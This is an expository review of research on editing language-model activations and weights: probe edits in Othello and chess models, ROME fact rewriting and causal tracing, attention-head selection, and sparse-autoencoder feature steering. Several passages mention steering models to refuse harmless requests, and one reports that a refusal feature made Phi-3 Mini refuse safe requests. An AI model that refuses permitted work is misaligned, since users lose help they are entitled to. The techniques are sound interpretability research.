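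| Average errors on 1,000 positions | No edit | Gradient through a non-linear probe | Adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two kinds of edit work about equally well for flips, even though one came with a wrong account of how the model stores the board. Their success showed that the information mattered to the model's moves, but not which account was right. A forecast did distinguish the two accounts. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probes were computing the colours from something linear underneath, while Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a truly non-linear representation.

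Nanda's first edits were cruder than those in the table, and their success was imperfect. At a single layer, he reversed the sign of one coordinate and multiplied it by a scale that he had to adjust from case to case. An ordinary legal move had a log-probability near −2 and an illegal one near −11. He considers a change such as raising a newly legal move from −11 to −4 a major effect. This makes the move about 1,100 times as likely as before, but still only about a seventh as likely as an ordinary legal one. By the later score, which depends only on the ranking of moves, this would be a complete success.

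The model's internal board explains only part of its play. From around move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model can take shortcuts when the board is nearly full, because most remaining squares are legal moves. Board edits late in the game still worked, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model may use both the board and shortcuts.

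### Accurate probes that edit badly

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, looked for cases where this approach fails. In one, he flipped the corner disc A1 from white to black, which should not have changed the legal moves. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so B2 flipped as well, and the model wrongly gave a low probability to the legal move B4. That output was correct for the board the edit had produced, with both discs flipped. Either the model itself mixes the two squares, or the probe had learned that one is a weak clue to the other.

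Baldwin also replaced the whole residual stream with one computed from a different board, in roughly 28,000 tests. The edits were cleanest at layers 4 and 5, although the probe was most accurate at layer 6. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear edits control the next move only at certain layers, about halfway through the model. The layer where a probe is most accurate is therefore a reasonable first place to try an edit, but edits may work better at another layer.

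His most telling failure came with a new model, trained on games he had biased so that each player favoured one corner of the board and chose the move nearest to it 80% of the time. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. Pushing along the probe's directions sometimes changed the model's top move, but it never removed the old preference, and stronger pushes made legal and illegal moves about equally likely. A probe on a model that had never seen the biased games still reached 93%, because a crowded corner reveals the preference, so most of the first probe's accuracy was available from the board alone.

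Redundancy can cause a similar failure. *Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (Tucker, Kuhl and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that stores the same property identically in two neurons. A probe can be perfectly accurate while reading only one of them. If the network acts on the other, an edit through the probe does not change its behaviour. The paper's remedy is to train the probe with dropout, which hides a random part of the activation so that the probe has to learn every copy.

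They tried this on an image classifier with about 51% accuracy, editing its activations to include whether the picture showed an animal or a vehicle. Edits through a one-layer probe raised accuracy to 53% without dropout and 54% with it. In a simulation of cars at a junction, dropout made no significant difference. Redundancy is a good explanation of how an accurate probe can fail, but these results don't suggest that dropout helps much.

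### How hard to push

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, repeated the Othello result in chess, using games by human players instead of random moves. Karvonen edited the model's internal representation of the board and also found a direction for the players' skill. Adding this direction raised the model's win rate by up to 2.6 times.

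Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, asked how strong a board edit should be. They trained a 12-layer model that recommended legal chess moves 99.9% of the time, with linear probes for the piece on each square. Their edit was

x ← x + η (u / ‖u‖) ‖LayerNorm(x)‖

where u is the probe's direction for a piece on a square, with a minus sign to remove the piece. Dividing by ‖u‖ gives the direction a length of 1, and the last factor sets the push relative to the size of the normalised activation. The strength is η.

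In one example, white opened by moving a pawn to e4, and the model put a probability of 0.764 on moving that pawn again. After Davis and Sukthankar erased the pawn with η = 1, the model put 0.39 on moving the d2 pawn and 0.30 on moving the g1 knight, both of which were still available to move.

For a systematic test, they took 500 games and at each point removed the piece that the model most wanted to move, so that its favourite move became illegal. They tried every strength from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and measured how much probability landed on legal moves. With a suitable strength, such as 0.3, the edit succeeded 92% of the time after the first move. Outside a narrow range it failed, and the centre of that range for move x was close to

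H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^(−x)

This gives 0.56 at x = 1, 0.33 at x = 3 and 0.30 at x = 5. The best strength falls as the input gets longer, with nearly all of the drop in the first few moves. The workable range also narrows as the game goes on, so a strength that is harmless early can ruin the output later.

Davis and Sukthankar suspect that each new token contributes proportionally less to the residual stream than earlier ones, and that a large push later in the game overwrites finer detail. The odd first move may have a simpler explanation. Nanda noticed that the norm of Othello-GPT's residual stream was about 20 times larger on the first move than on any other. If the same is true of the chess model, a push scaled to the normalised activation would be far too small on that move.

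The formula still summarises a search on one chess model. It would be a forecast only if it gave the right edit strength for a new model without another search.

### Edits with no readout behind them

All the edits so far began with something a person could name, such as a topic or a disc. A training procedure can also find a useful change to the activations without anyone knowing what the change means.

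Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Pass Once*, add a small network to a frozen language model at three of its middle layers. They call it a probe, but it reports nothing. It reads the residual stream r at five positions in the prompt and writes back

r ← r + a‖r‖u(r)

where the small network chooses both the direction u and the size a for each input. They trained it only to make the final answer correct. On αNLI, a test of choosing the more plausible of two explanations, it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 50.8% to 72.5%. The larger 7B model gained less, from 77.5% to 82.4%, and Mistral-7B barely changed.

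The small model started at about 50% on this test, which is what guessing would score, and another measurement suggests why. When the researchers swapped the order of the two explanations, the unedited model changed the position it chose only 5% of the time, so it was mostly choosing the same position regardless of which explanation was there. With the edit, it changed position 78% of the time. Much of the gain may come from reducing this position bias, in which case the edit did not necessarily improve the model's reasoning.

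Without a readout, we have little basis for forecasting side effects. The module trained on αNLI raised accuracy on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, from 68.7% to 72.9%, but lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, from 73.6% to 69.9%. It also damaged a separate readout, a fixed direction that Luo and colleagues used to score whether a prompt contained enough information to answer. On HellaSwag, the chance that this direction ranked a sufficient prompt above an insufficient one fell from 0.919 to 0.836 when the module was on. Luo and colleagues recovered 63% of the loss by training another small network to reconstruct the unedited activation. Anyone who runs a monitor and an edit on the same model should check for this kind of interference.

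They also compared reading hidden states with writing to them on one task, judging whether a passage could answer a question. On Qwen2.5-7B, the fixed direction was 82.5% accurate and lost only 2.3 points on datasets not used to derive it. The write-back module, retrained for this task, did slightly better on the datasets it was trained on but lost 16.4 points on new ones.

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, do without any added module and use the gradient of the model's own output. Suppose the model would continue "The key" with "is" and the researcher wants "are". The method raises the margin between the two words' scores:

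margin = z_are − z_is

At the last layer, each score is z_i = w_i·h + b_i, where w_i is the row for that word in the matrix that turns activations into scores. The gradient of the margin is therefore

d = w_are − w_is

This doesn't contain h, so it is the same for every sentence. The researchers take 30 steps of size 1, which adds 30d to h and raises the margin by exactly 30‖d‖². We can calculate both the direction and the size of the effect from the weights before running the edit. But this accurate prediction doesn't show how the model represents singular and plural, because it would work just as well for any two words in the vocabulary.

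Raising only the score for "are" is less effective, because an edit that raises it can raise the score for "is" even more. The researchers measured completeness (how fully the intended property changes) and selectivity (how little an unrelated property changes), both on a scale from 0 to 1. On Wikipedia sentences with Llama 3 8B, using the full margin gave a completeness of 0.94, compared with 0.74 for the target word alone.

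In that test, AlterRep, an older method that edits through linear probes, matched the margin method on completeness (0.95) but had lower selectivity (0.65 against 0.81). However, on one set of sentences in which a phrase appears away from its usual place, the margin method's selectivity was 0.47, while a one-step gradient edit through a probe scored a perfect 1.

These scores come from separate probes that read the edited activation, so even the probe-free method relies on probes to show that it worked. Khorasani and colleagues give examples of generated text from a version that also takes later words into account. In one, they set out to change "his" to "her" in a sentence about a boy taking his own bag. The model still wrote "the boy", but had him take "her own bag" and began the next sentence with "She".

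## Locating facts and editing them

Researchers found the best layers for board edits by trial and error. For facts, they hoped to avoid that search by finding where the model holds a fact and editing it there. A claim about where a model holds a fact is called a localisation. The best-known method for editing facts came from this idea. It works well, but later tests suggest that its success depends little on finding the fact's layer.

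### Tracing one fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, developed causal tracing to find which activations a model relies on to recall a fact. One of their prompts is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which GPT-2 XL should complete with "Seattle". Tracing involves three kinds of run:

1. **Clean run.** Run the prompt normally and save every activation.
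2. **Corrupted run.** Add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of which landmark the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes unlikely.
3. **Restored run.** Repeat the corrupted run, but put back one saved activation, at one layer and one token, and let the rest of the model run on from there. Do this for every layer and token in turn.

The effect of an activation is

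P("Seattle" with noise and that activation restored) − P("Seattle" with noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

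Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the model look up facts about the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any one of these middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting the fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) tests whether a reading of the model shows where to edit it, by rewriting one of the MLP's weight matrices. The model is no longer frozen after this edit, so ROME does not test modules attached to a frozen model.

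The last matrix in an MLP, W, turns an internal vector k into an output v = Wk. ROME treats W as a lookup table in which k is the key for a subject and v holds what the model recalls about it. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Average the internal vector at the last subject token over a set of texts ending in "Space Needle". This gives the key k*.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty discourages changes to how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that it remains a tower.
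3. Replace W with

W_new = W + (v* − Wk*)(u·)/(u·k*), where u = C⁻¹k*

Here (u·) means "take the dot product with u", and C is an estimate, from Wikipedia text, of how keys usually vary. Applying W_new to k* gives exactly v*. For any other key k, the output shifts by (v* − Wk*) times (u·k)/(u·k*), which is small when k has little in common with k*.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of false facts. After the edits, GPT-2 XL preferred the new answer on 100.0% of the original prompts and 96.4% of rephrasings. For similar subjects that should not change, it preferred the true answer 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edits. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer did as well on the original prompts, but the model then preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 40.4% of the time. ROME's edits work in only one direction, however. Changing the location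 the model gives for the Space Needle does not change which landmark it names for Seattle.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" also tested ROME at different layers and tokens. ROME worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, which the paper took as confirmation of its tracing results. But this compared average tracing effects with average edit success, so it doesn't tell an editor whether tracing a particular fact shows where to edit that fact.

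### Testing fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, already completed correctly. They traced each fact through the MLP layers, restoring five neighbouring layers at a time, and tried ROME at nine different layers. They scored each edit by

(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

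where p is the probability of the new, false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, this score should be higher at layers with larger tracing effects.

The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. Many facts traced most strongly to layers 1–3 or 16–20, but editing them at layer 6 still worked.

Hase and colleagues then used regressions to predict edit success. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation, the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Most of the 94.7% must come from ROME's failure at the last layer, because its average score was above 96% at every other layer. Tracing therefore had little variation left to predict at those layers. But tracing also added only 2.4 percentage points for rephrased prompts, where the choice of layer explained just 27.9% of the variation.

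Inserting a false fact may have been the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so the researchers tried four other editing problems. They used ROME, MEMIT (a similar method that spreads the change over several layers), and constrained fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table shows the most that tracing added to the explained variation with any of these methods.

| Editing problem | Aim for "Autonomous University of Madrid is located in" | Most that tracing added |
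|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original problem) | Make the model answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Bring back the answer it gave when the subject was noisy | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even with a noisy subject | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing copies the conditions of tracing almost exactly, but always editing an early-to-middle layer would still work better than using the trace to choose the layer. The basic finding also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

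Hase and colleagues' proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. This fits the earlier conjecture that the middle layers are interchangeable. They leave their explanation as a hypothesis and note that one difficulty with it is that arbitrarily swapping a transformer's layers does great damage.

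They still see some use in tracing, because it helped to show that the last subject token matters, and ROME works better on average at that token. Their tests covered only short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights.

Newer work mostly supports using tracing as a rough guide. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's city to layer 12, 16 or 20 depending on the wording of the prompt, so a single trace may not identify a stable layer. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits.

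*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports a more favourable result, with better and more specific edits at layers and word positions that had larger tracing effects. These are again average effects, so tracing could still be a poor guide to individual facts.

### Does a successful edit confirm the location?

Researchers often argue that if editing one place in a model changes a behaviour, the behaviour must be located there. Wang and Veitch (2025) tested this argument on inference-time intervention in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. This intervention edits a model at attention heads (the parallel units in an attention layer) chosen by a probe, with the aim of making the model more truthful.

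The experiment used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and scored answers for being both truthful and informative. With the usual steering vectors, editing the 16 heads with the most accurate probes worked clearly better than editing random sets of 16. But the same activations were used to choose the heads and to compute the vectors. A head whose activations barely separate true from false answers will probably get a noisy vector, so the random sets may have done worse because their edits were bad.

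A fair comparison needs the best possible edit at each place. Wang and Veitch searched for it by training an edit of the form

r ← r + (a·o) Wb

where r is the residual stream, o contains the outputs of all the heads in a layer, and W maps those outputs into the residual stream. The vector b sets the direction of the push and is zero except at the chosen heads, while a·o sets its strength. They trained a and b to make truthful answers more likely relative to false ones.

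Training edits on the 16 attention heads chosen by probing worked about as well as training them on all the heads, but random sets of 16 often did just as well. Of 24 random heads tried one at a time, five matched the result of training on all the heads, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

This is strong evidence that we can't infer a unique location from a successful edit. Some locations still worked better than others, since 19 of the 24 single heads fell short. The single-head edits were also less local than their name suggests, because a·o can depend on every head in the layer even when b changes only one. The experiment covered only one behaviour in one model.

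### Choosing heads by their effect

Location matters more in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wanted to control properties of a whole answer, such as being in verse, so they measured each attention head's effect on the probability of whole answers.

They start with two prompts that differ only in asking for prose or verse, and save the model's answer to each. They then run the prose prompt again with one head's output replaced by its output from the verse prompt, and compute

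effect = log P(verse answer) − log P(prose answer)

They ranked the heads by this effect and steered the top few per cent. Besides verse, they tried to make models refuse harmless requests and criticise a user's poem instead of flattering the user. They tested three models, each with 10 to 14 billion weights. A steered answer counted as a success only if a judge model also rated it fluent and relevant.

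| How the heads were chosen | Average success |
|---|---|
| Replacing each head's output, as above | 0.40 |
| A cheaper gradient approximation of the same effect | 0.40 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.34 |
| At random | 0.27 |
| Setting each head's output to zero | 0.26 |

These averages cover 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads, including many that nobody would use, so they mostly show how well each method works when the settings are poorly chosen. For refusal in Qwen-14B, steering the top 5% of heads succeeded 70–90% of the time at every strength from 4 to 9, while steering a random 5% never succeeded more than 68% of the time. But steering a random 10% succeeded 94% of the time at strength 8. Steering every head did equally well at strength 1, but succeeded only 6% of the time at strength 2. Good selection therefore widened the range of strengths that worked, but it wasn't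 necessary for a high success rate.

Selection also helped less when the edit involved training. At least one of the paper's methods significantly beat the probe or random baseline in 94% of comparisons when the edit used a simple difference in means, but in only 44% when the edit was trained. Success on new datasets ranged from 10–30% for reducing flattery to 40–80% for refusal.

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) also found in *COMPASS* that a head's effect is a better guide to whether to steer it than its probe accuracy. They steered models towards activations typical of correctly answered maths problems. They chose heads by calculating how much steering each one would raise the scores of first words that tend to precede correct answers. This improved accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 16 points on average. Steering the heads with the most accurate probes sometimes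 lowered accuracy sharply, as when Llama-3.1-8B fell from 40.8% to 23.6% on another maths test.

The phrase "where reasoning lives" in the title of *COMPASS* overstates the paper's findings. Correct answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and the steered model also began this way before working through the problem. The chosen heads may only control whether the model writes out its working, with the ability to do the maths located elsewhere.

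Choosing heads well might also reduce side effects. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that steering a few heads specialised for style harmed the text's coherence much less than steering the residual stream.

### What "localised" can mean

Much of the apparent conflict comes from using one word for several claims:

- **Readable:** a probe can recover the information at this place.
- **Causally involved:** restoring or replacing the activation here changes the answer.
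- **Editable:** some change here produces the wanted behaviour.
- **Unique:** no other place would do.

Causal tracing supports the claim that activations at a particular layer help the model recall a fact, but Hase and colleagues showed that tracing results are little help in choosing the best layer to edit. A successful edit shows that changing one part of the model can change its behaviour. Wang and Veitch showed that this doesn't mean the behaviour is localized in that part.

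The results on choosing heads fit with this because the methods make their edits differently. ROME searches for a new v* at whatever layer the editor picks, so it can compensate for a poor choice, as can Wang and Veitch's trained edits. A difference in means can't adapt, so its success depends much more on where it is applied.

How closely the measurement resembles the edit also matters. Causal tracing repairs a damaged prompt, whereas ROME overwrites a fact in a working model. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output from the verse prompt, then steered using averages of the same kind of output. Their measurement was close to a small trial of the edit, so it unsurprisingly predicted the result better than causal tracing did. *COMPASS* comes closer to a true forecast, because it ranks the heads from stored activations and the model's weights before steering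 any of them.

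## Turning labelled features up and down

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks an activation into a small number of features from a list of thousands. Each feature has a label in plain English, unlike an attention head, whose function researchers have to find out separately. The label does not always predict what the feature will do when it is turned up or down. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes an early success, in which researchers turned up a feature that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and Claude 3 Sonnet began talking about the bridge. Labels were much less reliable for the features related to bias and politics that the study then tested.

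### Encoding, labelling and clamping

An SAE is a small network that researchers train on a frozen model's activations, usually from one layer. It first encodes an activation h as a much longer list of numbers f, with one number for each feature:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. The SAE then rebuilds the activation from the few that remain:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b_dec

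Each d is a feature's direction, a vector of the same length as h. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term makes the copy accurate, and the second penalises using many features at once. *LangFIR* (2026) lists two other ways to limit the number of features used: keeping only the K largest numbers, or setting every number below a learned threshold to zero.

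An SAE can reconstruct its input accurately without recovering meaningful features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

Training uses no labels, so researchers add them afterwards. A language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains how to score that description. A judge model uses it to predict which new passages will activate the feature, and the score is the share of predictions that are correct. A label can therefore get a perfect score before anyone has tried steering with the feature.

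To steer, a researcher can clamp the feature, which means holding it at a chosen value α while the model runs. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out the steps:

1. Encode h, decode it again, and store the error e = h − ĥ.
2. Replace the feature's value f_j with α.
3. Decode the edited list and add e back.

All the other features cancel out, which leaves

h + (α − f_j)d_j

Clamping is therefore the same as adding a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. If the feature is at 3 on one token and at 0 on the next, clamping it to 100 adds 97d_j at the first token and 100d_j at the second. Without the third step's correction, the SAE's copying errors would enter the model along with the edit.

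### Anthropic's test on social bias

Anthropic chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, and steered Claude 3 Sonnet by adding multiples of each feature's direction at nine strengths from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's scores on general and medical knowledge stayed fairly stable, but outside that range they fell sharply. Surprisingly, the range was the same for all 29 features.

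Within the range, turning up some features changed the model's answers in the direction their labels suggested. Turning up "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, and turning up "Left-wing political ideologies" reduced them by 47%. A feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7% without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

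Other effects would have been hard to guess. Turning up the "Gender bias awareness" feature increased the gender bias score by 10%, although the label suggests it would reduce bias. It increased the age bias score even more, by 13%. The pro-life feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

Some of these side effects may come from associations the model learned in training rather than from the SAE. If opposition to abortion and opposition to immigration often appear together in the training text, any method that changes the model's answers on one may also change its answers on the other. In a small preliminary comparison, Anthropic found that changing the prompt was about as specific as steering features. The estimates are also noisy, because each one comes from ten sampled answers per question.

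Steering a more safety-relevant feature had similar side effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that it made Phi-3 Mini refuse safe requests more often and do worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on those tests, so refusals don't explain the lower scores.

### Features, lenses and probes in one form

Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, compared SAEs with other readouts by writing them all as an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation into readable numbers, the researcher edits one of them, and the decoder turns the result back into an activation:

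z = σ(hD), then edit z to z′, then h′ = g(z′)

For an SAE, D is the learned encoder. For the **logit lens**, D is the model's final matrix, which scores next tokens. Applying it at a middle layer gives a rough idea of what the model would predict if it stopped there. The **tuned lens** first applies a learned linear adjustment, because middle layers may represent information somewhat differently from the last one.

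Neither lens comes with a decoder, so Bhalla and colleagues made one from the pseudo-inverse, the nearest substitute for an inverse when a matrix isn't square. For the lenses and SAEs, they set the chosen entry of z to α times the largest entry. For probes and ordinary steering vectors, they added αv to the activation.

The study measured how often turning up a feature makes its topic appear in the output (the intervention success rate) and how much quality the text loses as that rate rises (the coherence trade-off). Llama 3.1 8B rated the text's grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Values of α aren't comparable across methods, so the study compared edits by their relative size, ‖h′ − h‖/‖h‖.

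The main test had ten simple topics, such as coffee, chess and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts.

| Method | Result on simple topics |
|---|---|
| Logit lens and tuned lens | Generally the highest success for a given edit size on GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B; success of about 0.5 and 0.6 with near-normal coherence |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both detection and steering | Available only for Gemma 2 2B, where it was the exception to the lenses' lead |
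| SAEs, probes and steering vectors | Needed much larger edits and had a worse trade-off on all four models |
| Prompting | Better than every edit on the three models that could follow the request; not possible on GPT-2 small |

This test suits the lenses because it counts a success when a word such as "coffee" appears, and a lens edit directly raises the score for that word. The margin method of Khorasani and colleagues had the same advantage. The researchers couldn't use the logit lens to make the model write in French because there was no suitable token to raise. They could use it for religious and gendered language, but no method worked consistently across models, and one intervention made a model claim that "the piano is actually a Christian Muslim".

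The probes steered poorly even though every one was 100% accurate on training and test data, for every topic and model, so an accurate readout doesn't guarantee good steering. Bhalla and colleagues think the probes often learned accidental patterns in the example sentences. They blame the SAEs' weakness mainly on bad labels. For instance, a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to be about beans.

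SAE edits were also nearly at right angles to lens edits for the same topic, even when both edits worked. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that SAEs and probes tend to capture the text the model has already read, while lenses capture what it is about to write.

### Detection and steering on AxBench

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured the two abilities separately. It tested two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per setting taken from the labels of public SAEs for those models.

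For detection, each method scored texts for a concept. The result is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing. For steering, a judge model gave each output 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the instruction (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a zero on any of the three makes the score zero. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and five others to measure the score.

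| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting, fine-tuning and difference in means all steered better than sparse autoencoders (SAEs), while linear probes did worse. Difference in means won only 58.7% of its direct comparisons with SAEs, counting each tie as half a win.

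In the two SAE rows, choosing features by how well they detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse. Linear probes were among the best detectors but the worst method in the table for steering. How well a direction detected a concept was therefore a poor guide to how well it would steer.

SAEs have also disappointed at detection, where a label only has to describe inputs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that SAEs were worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike the training data. Because of this and parallel work, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at tasks where SAEs had looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets.

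### Input features and output features

Researchers label a feature by what activates it, then steer with it to change what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that the features a concept activates are often different from the features that make the model write about it. They apply the logit lens to a feature's direction to list the 20 tokens that the direction most promotes, then compute two scores from the list.

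The **input score** is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are also on the list. For the **output score**, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the listed token that now ranks highest. If its rank is r, its probability is p and the vocabulary has |V| tokens, they compute

(1 − r/|V|) × p

and subtract the same quantity without the edit, which is usually close to zero.

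A feature at layer 8 of one Gemma 2 model responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.822 and an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up moderately did not bring the word into the text. When it was turned up strongly, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 promotes "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.808. Turning it up produced a fairly natural sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

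Few features score highly on both measures. Input features are common in the first half of the model, and output features are common in the last third. Even those that do score highly on both can have unexpected effects. For example, one such feature, for the word "contact", made the model write about "lenses", presumably because it continued the phrase "contact lenses".

Arad and colleagues then repeated AxBench's steering test on Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with a high enough output score.

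| SAE features used | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, in Arad and colleagues' own run | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Prompting, for comparison | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report that filtering features improves scores two to three times, but that figure compares the filtered features with Wu and colleagues' published scores. Filtering still helps when compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run, but the gain is smaller, about 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The filter also removes the concepts whose features fail it, while the scores for prompting and other methods cover every concept, so comparisons with those methods favour the filtered features.

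The output score is also a small trial of the edit, much like replacing an attention head's output before deciding whether to steer it. The trial takes only one forward pass per feature, and it makes the score a better guide to steering than the label.

### Newer ways to choose features

Wang and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models to test whether SAEs with better labels steer better. The rank correlation between label score and steering performance was about 0.30, so if we pick two of these SAEs at random, the one with the better label score also steers better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest when about 50 features were active per token and disappeared when many more were active.

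They then selected features by how much amplifying one changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Confidence here is

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

summed over the k most likely tokens, so a lower value means greater confidence. They reported steering scores 52.52% higher than with the output score, and the correlation with label quality fell to about zero. But they also tested several groups of features by steering and kept the best group for each SAE, so some of the gain may come from that search. The measure finds features with a large effect without indicating what the effect will be.

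Jørgensen and Hansen improved the labels instead. They took posts that users of eleven Stack Exchange forums had already tagged with terms such as "baseball". They labelled a feature with a tag if the feature's activity matched the posts with that tag, and kept the 50 best matches that passed their filters. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but remained below prompting.

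The researchers used the output score as a filter, but removing it made only a modest difference. This is the best evidence that a label based only on inputs can predict an effect on outputs. However, the set of features was unusually well matched, and each feature still needed its own search for the right strength. Jørgensen and Hansen also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the public SAEs they tried.

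They call feature steering "controlled damage", and their examples show why. With an alcohol feature turned up, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then advised the user to drink responsibly. With a bird feature turned up, it began a biography of Walt Disney by calling him a "mousey-looking bird". The judge model scored that answer zero on whether it included the concept, although it mentions a bird, so some apparent labelling failures may be judging errors.

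Steering is also difficult because an SAE can split one concept between several narrower features. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, ranked features by statistics such as a difference in means, then steered with 100 or more at once. Replacing half of the top 100 with random features from ranks 51 to 150 sometimes improved the result. Adding features whose directions resembled those of the top ones improved it more consistently. The largest gain was in detoxifying Llama 2 7B's text, where the success rate rose from 80.80% to 85.30%, but most gains were under two percentage points.

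### Is a label a forecast?

If someone has checked that a feature affects outputs and has found a workable strength, its label is a reasonable guide to the topic that will appear, but a poor guide to how large the effect will be, which way an opinion will move, or what else will change.

Even the topic of a model's answer can depend on how far a feature is turned up or down. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B labelled "AI self-disclaimer", for phrases such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions about itself and counted the answers that contained a disclaimer.

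| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Turning the feature down removed disclaimers, as its label suggests, but turning it up removed them too. At +500, the model often wrote philosophical musings. Most of these answers were badly repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a strict repetition check, although the usual detector of broken text flagged none of them.

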